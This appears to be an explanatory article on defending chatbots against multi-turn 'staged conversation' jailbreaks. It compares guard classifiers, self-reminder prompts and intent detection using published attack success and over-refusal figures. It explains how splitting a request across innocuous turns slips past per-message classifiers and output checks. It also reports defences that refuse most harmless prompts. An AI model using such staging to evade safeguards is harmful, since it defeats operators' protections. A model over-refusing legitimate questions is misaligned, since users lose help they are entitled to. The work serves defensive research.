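# Defences against multi-turn escalation: prompt classifiers, self-reminders, intent detection and refusals under staged conversation

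## How a chatbot's safeguards are layered, and what a staged conversation is

Chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, decline some requests. The companies publish usage rules, train the models to follow them and put further checks around the models. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a forbidden answer despite these safeguards. Early research on jailbreaks dealt mostly with single-message attempts. In multi-turn escalation, or a *staged conversation*, the user spreads the request over several messages that each look acceptable on their own.

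The defences include separate classifiers that label messages as safe or unsafe, safety instructions in the prompt, attempts to infer what the user wants, the model's learned tendency to refuse, and checks on the finished answer. Researchers designed several of these for single messages and later tried to extend them to whole dialogues.

### One message through a deployed chatbot

When a user sends a message, the operator's software combines it with the system prompt (standing instructions written by the operator) and the conversation history (all earlier messages and replies). The model processes all of this again before each reply. One user message and the model's reply to it make up a *turn*.

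Some operators also put safety rules in the system prompt or wrap a safety instruction around every user message. This technique, called the *self-reminder*, changes the text the model responds to but cannot block anything. It works only to the extent that the model responds differently.

Before a message reaches the model, it may pass through an input classifier. This is usually a *guard model*, a separate language model whose only job is to label text as safe or unsafe. For each user prompt, the guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a verdict and a score for each category of harm. The application can then let the prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user for clarification, log it or pass it to a human. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can therefore treat the same score differently.

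In practice, the layers overlap. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for one type of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can immediately add instructions to Claude's system prompt. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

Then the model answers or declines. Its learned tendency to decline is the *trained refusal*. Some designs first add a step of *intent detection*, in which the model or a helper works out what the user is trying to obtain. Developers often test this layer by itself. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran without the classifiers that protect the model in production, and OpenAI points out that they measure one layer of several. It is easy to mistake a published refusal rate for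 the model alone for that of the full system, or the reverse.

An *output check* examines the answer before the user gets it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence design for AI agents, treats this check as the last point of enforcement, which can block a reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. This is useful because a dangerous answer can do harm regardless of how the conversation led to it. But if the user collects the dangerous material in pieces, each piece may pass the check.

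Slower checks run after the chatbot has replied. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate; it can warn an account holder or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. These checks come too late to stop the original reply, but they can affect later ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

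A defence's *observation scope* is the amount of material it can examine. An input classifier may examine one message, and an output check may examine one exchange, meaning the last message and its answer. The model has the whole conversation, and account-level monitoring can cover several conversations. Companies have been widening the scope. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that a message can seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across conversations, suggests something worse. In May, it reported changes to ChatGPT aimed at such patterns. The Astra system card describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signals from different conversations.

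### What makes a conversation staged

A quiz programme's chatbot might be allowed to talk with contestants about anything except tomorrow's answer. If a contestant asks for the answer outright, the chatbot refuses. But the contestant could instead ask which century the quiz will cover, later which country, and then for a hint or two of the kind a host would happily give, until only one answer fits. No single question breaks the rule, and another contestant could ask exactly the same questions out of curiosity about the programme.

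A little notation makes the difficulty precise. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the conversation at turn *t* as

(*u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ)

where each *u* is a user message and each *a* is the model's reply. The sequence ends with a user message because the model has not answered it yet. A defence with the narrowest scope computes a score from *u*ₜ alone. A defence with conversation scope computes it from the whole sequence.

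Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1 and the operator blocks anything above 0.5. If every question in the quiz conversation scores 0.2, the classifier passes them all because it scores each one separately. The operator could lower the threshold below 0.2, but that would also block everyone who asks which century the quiz covers. A score over the whole history can reach 0.6 by the fifth turn, even though the fifth message alone scores 0.2. That score should also include the chatbot's replies, because they show how much it has already disclosed and are part of the text that conditions the model's next answer.

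In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) took two defences made for single messages and applied them separately at every turn of a conversation. The results depended heavily on the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one of the two defences cut the success rate of an automated attack called Tempest from 84.3% to 2.6%. Against another attack, X-Teaming, the same defence only reduced it from 100% to 63.5%. Judging messages one at a time can therefore work against staged conversations, but it is unreliable, which may make it nearly as bad as a safeguard that doesn't work at all.

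Ma and colleagues also found that over 70% of the attacks triggered no refusal from their own history-based system until the second turn or later. They take this as support for tracking risk across turns, but the support is limited because a classifier that scores each message separately could also flag the second message. The figure shows when the evidence appeared, but not whether the system needed the conversation history to detect it.

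Staging also weakens the usual argument for having many layers. Suppose an input classifier misses 20% of harmful requests and an output check misses 20% of harmful answers. If the two fail on unrelated cases, only 4% get past both. A staged conversation makes the layers more likely to fail together. The mild wording that gets a message past the classifier also makes the model less likely to refuse, and dividing the request into pieces also leaves the output check with only a harmless-looking piece to examine. The layers are still worth having, but multiplying their miss rates underestimates how much gets through.

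### Two ways to fail

The standard measure of an attack is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. For a defence, lower is better. The opposite failure is *over-refusal*, declining harmless requests. Many papers report this as the compliance rate on a set of harmless prompts, where higher is better.

Either number alone is close to meaningless. A chatbot that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and some real defences come close to doing that. Ma and colleagues found that a defence called SAGE cut the success rate of X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B from 86.7% to 17.5% on one set of harmful requests, but the defended model also refused 99.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound unsafe. Their own system made more familiar errors, with false alarms mainly triggered by single words, such as "kill"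 in a question about how to kill a process (stop a program).

Miah and colleagues deliberately produced the same trade-off. They trained a variant of their defence with a simpler reward that mainly penalised harmful content, and left out the training examples of sensitive but harmless requests. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on 0.8% of goals against this variant, the best figure in the paper. But the variant also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, compared with 7.0% for the full version, because refusing was always the safe choice under that reward.

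Both errors become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If a check wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless turns, independently, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations. An attacker can also keep trying, and a model that withstands 90% of independent attempts withstands ten in a row only about 35% of the time. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra account for this: they allow *n* attempts and pass the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

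### A side-by-side comparison

In most papers on defences, researchers test their own system against a few rivals, on attacks and models they chose, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. In August 2026, Miah and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Amazon published the broadest comparison of the defences covered in the coming sections, along with TRACE, a model they trained to write out an assessment of the user's intent before each reply.

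They applied every defence to the same target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The harmful goals came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Of 300 goals they used 180 for training and validation and kept 120 for the final test. Seven automated attack frameworks then pursued those 120 goals, in most cases with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the user. The six rivals to TRACE were these:

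- Self-Reminder-MT, which puts safety instructions in the prompt;
- LLaMA-Guard-3-MT, which uses a guard model;
- X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, both models with extra training on staged conversations;
- STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety before it answers;
- NBF, a filter that follows the path of the dialogue.

To measure over-refusal, they gave the model 2,077 harmless prompts from the PHTest benchmark and 250 from XSTest, and counted the share it answered in full.

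Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on 74.9% of goals on average, and the model fully answered 93.0% of the harmless prompts (93.2% on PHTest, 92.8% on XSTest). These two figures are the baseline for the comparison. A perfect defence would reduce the attack success rate to zero and keep the rate of full answers the same or raise it slightly, since the undefended model fails to fully answer about one harmless prompt in fourteen.

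| Attack | Attempts allowed per goal | ASR without defence | In TRACE's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 3 conversations, up to 7 turns each | 90.8% | yes |
| Crescendo | 3 conversations, up to 10 turns each | 74.2% | yes |
| ActorAttack | up to 3 conversations | 45.0% | yes |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 3 parallel searches, up to 10 iterations each | 98.3% | yes |
| ICON | up to 6 attempts | 86.7% | yes |
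| FITD | up to 3 attempts | 80.8% | no |
| AMA | up to 9 attempts | 48.3% | no |

The attacks differ a good deal in the number of attempts allowed and the method used to judge whether an answer is harmful. Miah and colleagues kept each attack's original judging method so that their figures would stay comparable with earlier work on the same attack. As a result, a 45% on one attack can't be compared directly with a 90% on another, and the 74.9% is an average over seven different scales. Comparing two defences on the same attack is much safer, but each of the 120 goals is worth 0.8 percentage points, so a gap of four points is a difference of only five goals.

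To get at the attacker's effort, Miah and colleagues add a second measure, the Defense Robustness Index. It starts from the cost of one success:

cost per success = average effort per goal ÷ ASR

The index is the average effort per success with the defence in place, divided by the same figure without it. Imagine an attack that may try each of 100 goals up to three times. Against the undefended model, it succeeds on 80 goals and uses an average of 1.6 attempts per goal, failures included, so each success takes 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2 attempts. Against the defended model, it succeeds on 20 goals and uses an average of 2.8 attempts per goal, so each success takes 2.8 ÷ 0.2 = 14 attempts. The index is 14 ÷ 2 = 7, meaning each success takes seven times as many attempts with the defence in place. Effort is measured in turns for some attacks and in attempts or search iterations for others, but the unit cancels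 in the division.

The index changes mostly with the ASR. In the example, the fall in ASR from 80% to 20% raises the index by a factor of 4, while the additional attempts raise it by a factor of only 1.75, which the cap on attempts keeps small. The index is also unstable when successes are rare. TRACE's highest value, 122 against ICON, is based on two successful goals out of 120, and one fewer success would have roughly doubled it. Very large values are best read as a sign that attacks almost never succeeded, not as a precise measure of the effort an attack takes.

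The comparison as a whole warrants some caution because the team that ran it also built one of the competing defences. This is normal in the field and does not make the numbers wrong, but the team also chose the attacks and set up the rival defences. It wrote the multi-turn versions of Self-Reminder and Llama Guard, and it retrained X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard from their published data. Someone with a stake in those defences might have got better results from them.

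TRACE also had a head start. Its training conversations came from five of the seven attacks, and part of them from the very pairing used in the test, Qwen3-32B against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test goals were new to it, but the style of attack was not. FITD and AMA, which it had not met in training, are the fairer trial. (NBF had seen two of the seven attacks in its own training, and STAIR had seen no staged conversations at all, so the rivals did not start level with each other either.)

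The team tested all six rivals on a single model with 8 billion parameters and repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, only for TRACE. The 74.9% is therefore not an estimate of how a leading commercial chatbot would fare. Refusal rates can differ widely between models. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison also tests each defence alone, whereas a deployed chatbot uses several together.

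The most important limit for staged conversations is that the harmless test sets, PHTest and XSTest, consist of single prompts. They can show whether a defence refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, but not whether it starts refusing during a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject. One would expect that second error from a defence that accumulates evidence over turns. Miah and colleagues report that TRACE's warning signs stayed near zero throughout harmless multi-turn dialogues, but they give no matching figure for the six rivals. A good compliance rate in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that a defence would still answer a nurse or a crime novelist by the fifteenth turn.

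## Llama Guard and Prompt Guard: classifiers built to judge one message

Meta publishes two families of safety classifiers that developers can download and place around a chatbot. Llama Guard is a language model that compares a message or an answer with a written policy. Prompt Guard is far smaller and looks for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. Researchers who study staged conversations use both, either as baselines or as parts of their own systems. Meta built them mainly to judge one message or one answer at a time, which causes most of their trouble with staged conversations.

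### Llama Guard: a policy goes in, a label comes out

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took a general language model with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, and trained it for a single job. Its input has four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers;
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
- the conversation;
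- the format of the output.

The model then writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and lists the violated categories on the next line. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The operator can therefore use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score.

The operator can also change the policy, since it is part of the input. To make the model follow the categories in its input rather than a memorised list, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the training examples. In some examples they removed the violated category and changed the label to "safe". The model adapted fairly well to a policy it had not trained on. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.847, where 1 means that a classifier ranks every unsafe item above every safe one. OpenAI's own moderation tool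 scored 0.856, and the model reached 0.872 with a few examples of each category in its input. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real exchanges between users and chatbots, the model scored only 0.626, but still beat OpenAI's tool, which scored 0.588.

Llama Guard's training data came from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first user message of each conversation. A Llama model wrote new answers to those messages, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house experts labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs. Every training example therefore had only one turn, although the input format allowed several.

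Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and comes with 14 default categories. AI Viewer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a third-party listing, dates its release to April 2025, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still describes it as the company's latest safeguard model. PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, another third-party listing, gives a context window of 163,800 tokens, while Inan and colleagues trained the first version on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

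Meta's template for the current model can hold several turns, but it ends with a request for a safety assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the chatbot. Although earlier turns can influence the verdict as context, the last message in a staged conversation may well be safe.

Newer guard models from other companies work in much the same way. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (August 2026) has 3.8 billion parameters and a context window of about 32,000 tokens. The operator writes a yes-or-no question about the content, and the score is the model's relative preference between "yes" and "no". Mistral AI says the content can be a prompt, a response, a prompt with its response, or an image with optional text, but doesn't list a whole dialogue.

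### Prompt Guard: a small filter for override attempts

The current version, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger is less than a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 4. Both are encoders, which process the whole input at once and return a label, whereas Llama Guard is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. Prompt Guard needs no policy or template. It takes a string of text and returns "benign" or "malicious" with a score. In the usage example in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a message that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

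Prompt Guard's context window is 512 tokens, somewhere under 400 English words. One long chatbot answer can fill it. For longer inputs, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Prompt Guard also has a narrow target. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model labels a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The quiz contestant from the previous section, who extracts tomorrow's answer through a series of friendly questions, never tries to override anything, so "benign" would be the correct label for every question. A developer who relies on Prompt Guard alone to catch staged conversations is using it for a task it was not designed to do.

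### Five turns under the threshold

In the quiz example every question got the same low score. The scores of a staged conversation can also climb from turn to turn and still stay below a threshold of 0.5:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The classifier detects some risk, but it compares each score with the threshold separately and so blocks nothing. The operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.40 to stop the fifth message, or to 0.30 to stop the third, which comes before the chatbot has given away most of what the user wants.

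A lower threshold also means more false alarms, which add up over a conversation. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless turns is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The 18% in the previous section is this formula with *f* = 1% and *n* = 20. If the lower threshold raises *f* to 5%, the result rises to about 64%. To keep the false-positive rate for whole conversations at 1%, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one harmless message in 2,000.

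In practice, errors cluster in certain conversations rather than occurring independently. A nurse who asks about overdoses will probably set off the same false alarm several times, while someone planning a holiday will never set it off. This clustering lowers the share of conversations affected. In the extreme case, where every turn of an affected conversation is flagged, only 1% of conversations are affected. But those users can hardly use the chatbot, and they are likely to be people with a legitimate interest in a sensitive subject.

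If the operator treats the five scores as independent probabilities of harm, the chance that at least one message is harmful comes to 83%. But a harmless conversation of twenty turns that score 0.10 each comes to 88% by the same calculation, so this way of combining scores fails. Any method that accumulates evidence has to distinguish rising scores from a long run of steady low ones.

A per-message classifier can miss a staged conversation for at least three reasons. The operator's software may not pass it the conversation history, the history may exceed its input limit, or its developers may not have trained it on such histories. Each problem has a different remedy, and the experiments below only partly separate them.

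### When the classifier does not see the history

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of applying a single-message classifier to a conversation. Its detector, BAGEL, consists of nine copies of the larger Prompt Guard 2, each further trained on a different dataset of single prompts. For each input, BAGEL picks some of the copies at random, averages their adjusted scores and flags the input if the average reaches 0.5. The extra training widens the range of prompts that Prompt Guard detects, since the datasets include openly harmful requests as well as attempts to override instructions.

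The test set contained 2,400 conversations from three public datasets, roughly half of them attacks. In one condition, the detector scored each turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn looked malicious. In the other, it scored all the turns joined into one text. Hassan and colleagues did not train BAGEL on multi-turn conversations or adapt the rival detectors to the test set.

| Detector | Attacks missed: joined text | Attacks missed: turn by turn | False alarms: joined text | False alarms: turn by turn |
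|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, 5 copies | 10.6% | 5.4% | 74.8% | 89.4% |
| BAGEL, 9 copies | 15.5% | 18.0% | 50.8% | 59.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 88.6% | 70.9% | 6.2% | 23.9% |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2 billion parameters) | 83.5% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 19.6% |

Hassan and colleagues call the share of missed attacks the "attack success rate". No chatbot responded in this test, so these percentages are not comparable with the attack success rates in other studies.

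Scoring turn by turn raised the false alarms of every detector in the table, as expected from the arithmetic above. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless conversations when it scored them as joined text and 23.9% when it scored them turn by turn. Turn-by-turn scoring also led OpenAI's tool, ShieldGemma and the five-copy version of BAGEL to miss fewer attacks. This is more surprising because the joined text contains everything in the separate turns. A plausible explanation is that a suspicious sentence is easier to detect in a short message than in a long, mostly innocent text, particularly for a classifier trained on short messages. If so, adding the conversation history can make a classifier that wasn't trained to use it miss more attacks.

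BAGEL's headline result should be read with great caution. Hassan and colleagues rank the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught). With five copies and joined text, BAGEL scored 0.660, ahead of the much larger rivals in the comparison. But the reported error rates imply that about 48% of the conversations were attacks, and a detector that flagged every conversation in such a set would score about 0.65. BAGEL came fairly close to doing so, wrongly flagging three quarters of the harmless conversations. The nine-copy version scored 0.704, which is a more meaningful improvement. Hassan and colleagues point out that a rival, ToxicDetector, still beats it on balanced accuracy (0.72 against 0.67), which gives equal weight to attacks and harmless conversations. ToxicDetector missed 48.6% of attacks but wrongly flagged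 only 6.7% of harmless conversations.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers trained two small encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, to recognise harmful answers instead of harmful messages. They took the training labels from a majority vote of seven existing judges, including Llama Guard 3 and 4. They then tested the encoders and the other judges on 42,899 answers from four recent models. Some answers responded to a single request. The rest came at the end of staged conversations that divided the harm among sub-questions, escalated towards it gradually, or placed it in an innocent-looking context. The encoders saw only the last question and its answer.

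| Judge | Missed: single request | Missed: divided harm | Missed: escalation | Missed: innocent context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million | 30.5% | 50.6% | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Encoder, 400 million | 13.2% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.8% | 67.1% | 74.8% | 63.2% |

Jeon and colleagues identify divided harm as the encoders' main weakness and attribute it to the missing history. The smaller encoder's results fit this account, since it missed half of those cases, compared with 30.5% of single requests. But the larger encoder also lacked the history, and it missed divided harm less often than any other category.

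They attribute the larger encoder's improvement to its size, but much of the difference in misses may come from where each encoder's threshold ended up. The larger encoder flagged 13.4% of all answers and the smaller one 4.8%, and a classifier that flags more answers will usually miss fewer harmful ones. Only about 30% of the larger encoder's flags were correct, compared with 52% of the smaller one's. On a measure that does not depend on the threshold (how often a harmful answer scores higher than a harmless one), the two were about equal, at 0.929 for the larger and 0.939 for the smaller.

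Staging accounted for only part of Llama Guard's misses. Llama Guard 4 did worst on escalation, missing 74.8%, but it also missed 61.8% when there was no staging. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less on divided harm than on single requests. These miss rates may be inaccurate because Jeon and colleagues took the correct labels from the source benchmarks, where they describe the prompt and not the answer. If a model refuses a harmful request and the judge correctly passes the refusal, that can still count as a miss. Refusals are probably more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so comparisons between conversation types are also unreliable.

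### When the history does not fit

Length is no longer a serious obstacle for the current Llama Guard in ordinary conversations, but it remains one for Prompt Guard almost from the start. If each question is 50 tokens long and each answer 300, a conversation exceeds Prompt Guard's 512-token limit in the second turn. It exceeds 4,096 tokens, the length at which Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard, in the twelfth turn, or earlier once the policy text is counted. Llama Guard 4's limit of 163,800 tokens leaves room for more than 400 turns.

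Meta's advice to split long text and scan the pieces works if the attack is in one place, such as a hidden instruction in a long document. It doesn't help against an attack that depends on how the pieces relate, because the classifier evaluates each piece without the context of the others.

Hassan and colleagues instead cut BAGEL's joined text off at 512 tokens. If the cut removed the end, as truncation usually does, it removed the turns in which a staged conversation reaches its goal. BAGEL's joined-text results therefore reflect both a short window and a lack of suitable training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. ShieldGemma's result is easier to interpret, because the cut was a consequence of Prompt Guard's window. ShieldGemma still missed 83.5% of the attacks in the joined text, compared with 43.1% in the same team's test on single prompts. The prompts came from different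 datasets, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is hard to attribute to a short window.

### When the training never included such conversations

The multi-turn test of Llama Guard 3 by Miah and colleagues comes closest to isolating the third reason. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version the full conversation, which should have fitted within its input limit because most of the attacks used ten turns or fewer. They changed the guard's instructions but did not retrain it. The new instructions were to consider how the user's requests were developing, and to treat a message as unsafe if the conversation was heading towards harm, even if the message looked harmless alone. The guard ran after each of the chatbot's replies, and a generic refusal replaced any reply it flagged.

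Llama Guard 3 lowered the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 55.1%, the smallest reduction among the six rival defences in the comparison. The chatbot still fully answered 90.3% of the harmless prompts, the highest rate among the six and close to the 93.0% it answered with no defence.

Results varied widely around this average. With the guard in place, success rates ranged from 20.8% for ActorAttack to 94.2% for Chain-of-Attacks. The undefended rates also differed, so the reductions are more informative. Against FITD, the guard cut the rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, or 66 fewer of the 120 harmful goals, and came within two percentage points of the best rival defence. Against X-Teaming, it cut the rate from 90.8% to 89.2%, a difference of two goals, so testing only on FITD would have greatly overstated the guard's protection against X-Teaming.

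A lack of suitable training may explain the weak average, although the model was trained on some multi-turn conversations. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the English training data come from the first Llama Guard, while the added multilingual data contain both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Ordinary multi-turn conversations are still poor preparation for staged ones, because they don't teach a model to recognise gradual deception.

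The set-up may also have worsened the guard's results. Miah and colleagues gave it only the names of the harm categories, although Meta's template has room for full descriptions. Each attack also came with its own judge of what counts as harmful, so an answer could pass Meta's policy and still count as a success for the attacker. Training on conversation histories would not remove such disagreements, because they come from different rules. Several teams have since tested the training explanation directly by training a guard on whole dialogues and measuring how much it improves.

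### The case for a cheap first filter

Developers of small classifiers can reasonably answer most of this by saying that a first filter doesn't have to catch everything. According to Meta's model card for the original *Prompt Guard 86M*, developers typically want to give users flexibility and to filter only "explicitly violating prompts". Meta also offers LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models, so it doesn't present any one of them as sufficient. Jeon and colleagues likewise recommend encoders as efficient first-line filters, backed by larger judges or systems that follow the whole conversation.

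On the same machine, the 150-million-parameter encoder processed up to 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3. At those settings, the median delay was 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder and 718 for Llama Guard 4. A user would not notice the encoder's delay but might well notice Llama Guard 4's before every reply. Jeon and colleagues add that the encoders can run on ordinary processors costing $0.25 an hour to rent, compared with about $22 an hour for the machine in their speed test.

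Whether the argument holds against staged conversations depends on what happens to the messages that the filter passes. In one arrangement, the filter blocks blatant attacks, and everything else goes on to the model's own refusals and an output check. A miss then does little harm, as long as the later layers are reasonably good at stopping this kind of attack. In the other arrangement, the filter selects which messages a more compute-intensive judge examines, so the judge never examines the messages it misses. A lightweight filter is likely to miss the mild messages of a staged conversation.

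An advantage of the second arrangement is that a false alarm slows the reply instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can set the threshold far lower than would be tolerable for blocking. At a threshold of 0.2, four of the five turns in the example above would go to the larger judge. If a tenth of all messages went there, the average delay at the speeds Jeon and colleagues measured would be about 75 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the delay from sending every message. However, the larger judge would need to see the whole conversation and be trained to recognise where it is going. If it sees only the flagged message, it will probably find the question harmless and let it through.

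## Self-Reminder: repeating the safety policy in the prompt

An operator can add a self-reminder by editing the prompt, without the second model or threshold that the classifiers in the previous section need. It also seems well suited to staged conversations, because the operator can repeat the safety instructions at every turn.

### Safety text around every message

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed safety instructions around the user's message. Before the message, they told ChatGPT to answer responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and after it they repeated the instruction.

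Xie and colleagues took the idea for Self-Reminder partly from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intended behaviour, and partly from jailbreaks. In many jailbreaks, the user tells the chatbot to enter a "mode" in which its rules don't apply. They reasoned that if ChatGPT follows instructions about its mode, the operator can set a responsible mode at the outermost level of the prompt.

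To test this, they combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions, making 580 single messages. They kept only jailbreak prompts that had succeeded more than 20% of the time against the undefended ChatGPT, which somewhat raises the attack success rate measured without the defence.

| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
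| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

Vicuna's developers did not emphasize safety training, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only a model that has already learned the relevant values.

Xie and colleagues report two other results that are relevant to staged conversations. The reminder worked better against openly "toxic" instructions, such as requests for blackmail letters, than against requests for misinformation. They suggest that toxic instructions often contain words with obvious ill intent. Staged conversations tend to avoid such words. In tests of attempts to extract private email addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts from 62.6% to 21.0% on one set of addresses, but that of multi-step prompts only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

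The reminder seemed to have few side effects. ChatGPT's scores on summarising, translation and most other standard language tasks hardly changed. But these tasks rarely involve sensitive topics, so they could not show whether the reminder makes a chatbot refuse harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

### Goal prioritization: stating which goal comes first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that a reminder stresses safety but does not specify what the model should do when safety and helpfulness conflict. They state in their prompt that safety comes first, and include two worked examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. They also ask the model to write a short analysis of whether the request conflicts with this priority before it answers.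 The operator can hide this analysis from the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested the goal-prioritization prompt on 1,000 single messages. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 66.4% of the time without a defence, 28.1% with Self-Reminder and 3.6% with goal prioritization. For GPT-4, the figures were 48.3%, 7.2% and 3.1%. The rate for ChatGPT with goal prioritization rose to 10.8% without the worked examples and to 10.5% without the analysis. Both rates are still well below Self-Reminder's 28.1%, which suggests that stating the priority accounts for some of the improvement. However, the researchers did not report results for the priority statement alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

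Goal prioritization also became more effective as model size increased, while Self-Reminder became less effective. Across Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, goal prioritization cut the attack success rate by 39%, 68% and 72%, compared with 24%, 20% and 17% for Self-Reminder. Zhang and colleagues attribute goal prioritization's improvement to the larger models' better ability to follow instructions, which did not help Self-Reminder's general request to be responsible.

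Goal prioritization also lowered the ratings of ordinary answers. On one set of everyday questions, an automated judge preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of an older model 96.3% of the time without the defence and 87.5% with it. For the smallest Vicuna model, the rate fell from 72.5% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues note that the defence shortened the answers of smaller models, which may have influenced the judge.

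Newer models also vary widely. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), an attack succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with goal prioritization and 17.6% against GPT-5.1, but over 85% against GPT-4o and open models from Mistral.

### A reminder about the whole conversation

For their comparison of defences, Miah and colleagues adapted Self-Reminder to staged conversations. They kept the original text around every user message and added a long system prompt. Under this prompt, the model should consider before each reply what the user is trying to achieve across all turns, whether the conversation is moving gradually towards harm, and whether earlier turns make the current request more dangerous than it looks. It should also check whether a request it already refused has come back in a new form. The model should decline if the conversation as a whole is heading towards harm, even if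 each step looks innocent, but not merely because a topic is sensitive.

| Attack | Turns per conversation | ASR without defence | ASR with reminder | Increase in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | up to 7 | 90.8% | 71.7% | 1.7 times |
| Chain-of-Attacks | up to 5 | 98.3% | 70.8% | 1.8 times |
| ICON | 3 | 86.7% | 61.7% | 2.0 times |
| FITD | about 8 | 80.8% | 40.8% | 2.9 times |
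| Crescendo | up to 10 | 74.2% | 25.8% | 3.7 times |
| AMA | 3 or 4 | 48.3% | 25.2% | 2.3 times |
| ActorAttack | up to 7 | 45.0% | 11.7% | 4.1 times |
| Average | | 74.9% | 44.0% | |

The last column is the Defense Robustness Index from the first section. An increase of 1.7 to 4.1 times might discourage someone who types every message by hand, but probably not someone who runs automated attacks.

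The average reduction of 31 percentage points exceeds Llama Guard 3's 20 points in the same comparison. But the reminder also lowered the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in full from 93.0% to 61.1%. With Llama Guard, the share was 90.3%. The reminder therefore stopped the model from fully answering about a third of the harmless prompts it had answered before, though it may have answered some of them partially rather than refusing.

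This happened even though the system prompt warned against refusing sensitive topics and single prompts have no earlier conversation that could look suspicious. The reminder seems to have made this model more cautious in general rather than better at recognising a staged conversation. X-Guard, which relies on extra training, reached almost the same average attack success rate (44.4%) while fully answering 87.5% of the harmless prompts, so this level of protection does not require such a large loss.

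A stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or an improved prompt might do better, and the comparison did not include goal prioritization. But the adapted prompt already describes the problem quite precisely, so its failure against X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks needs an explanation.

### Does the instruction fade?

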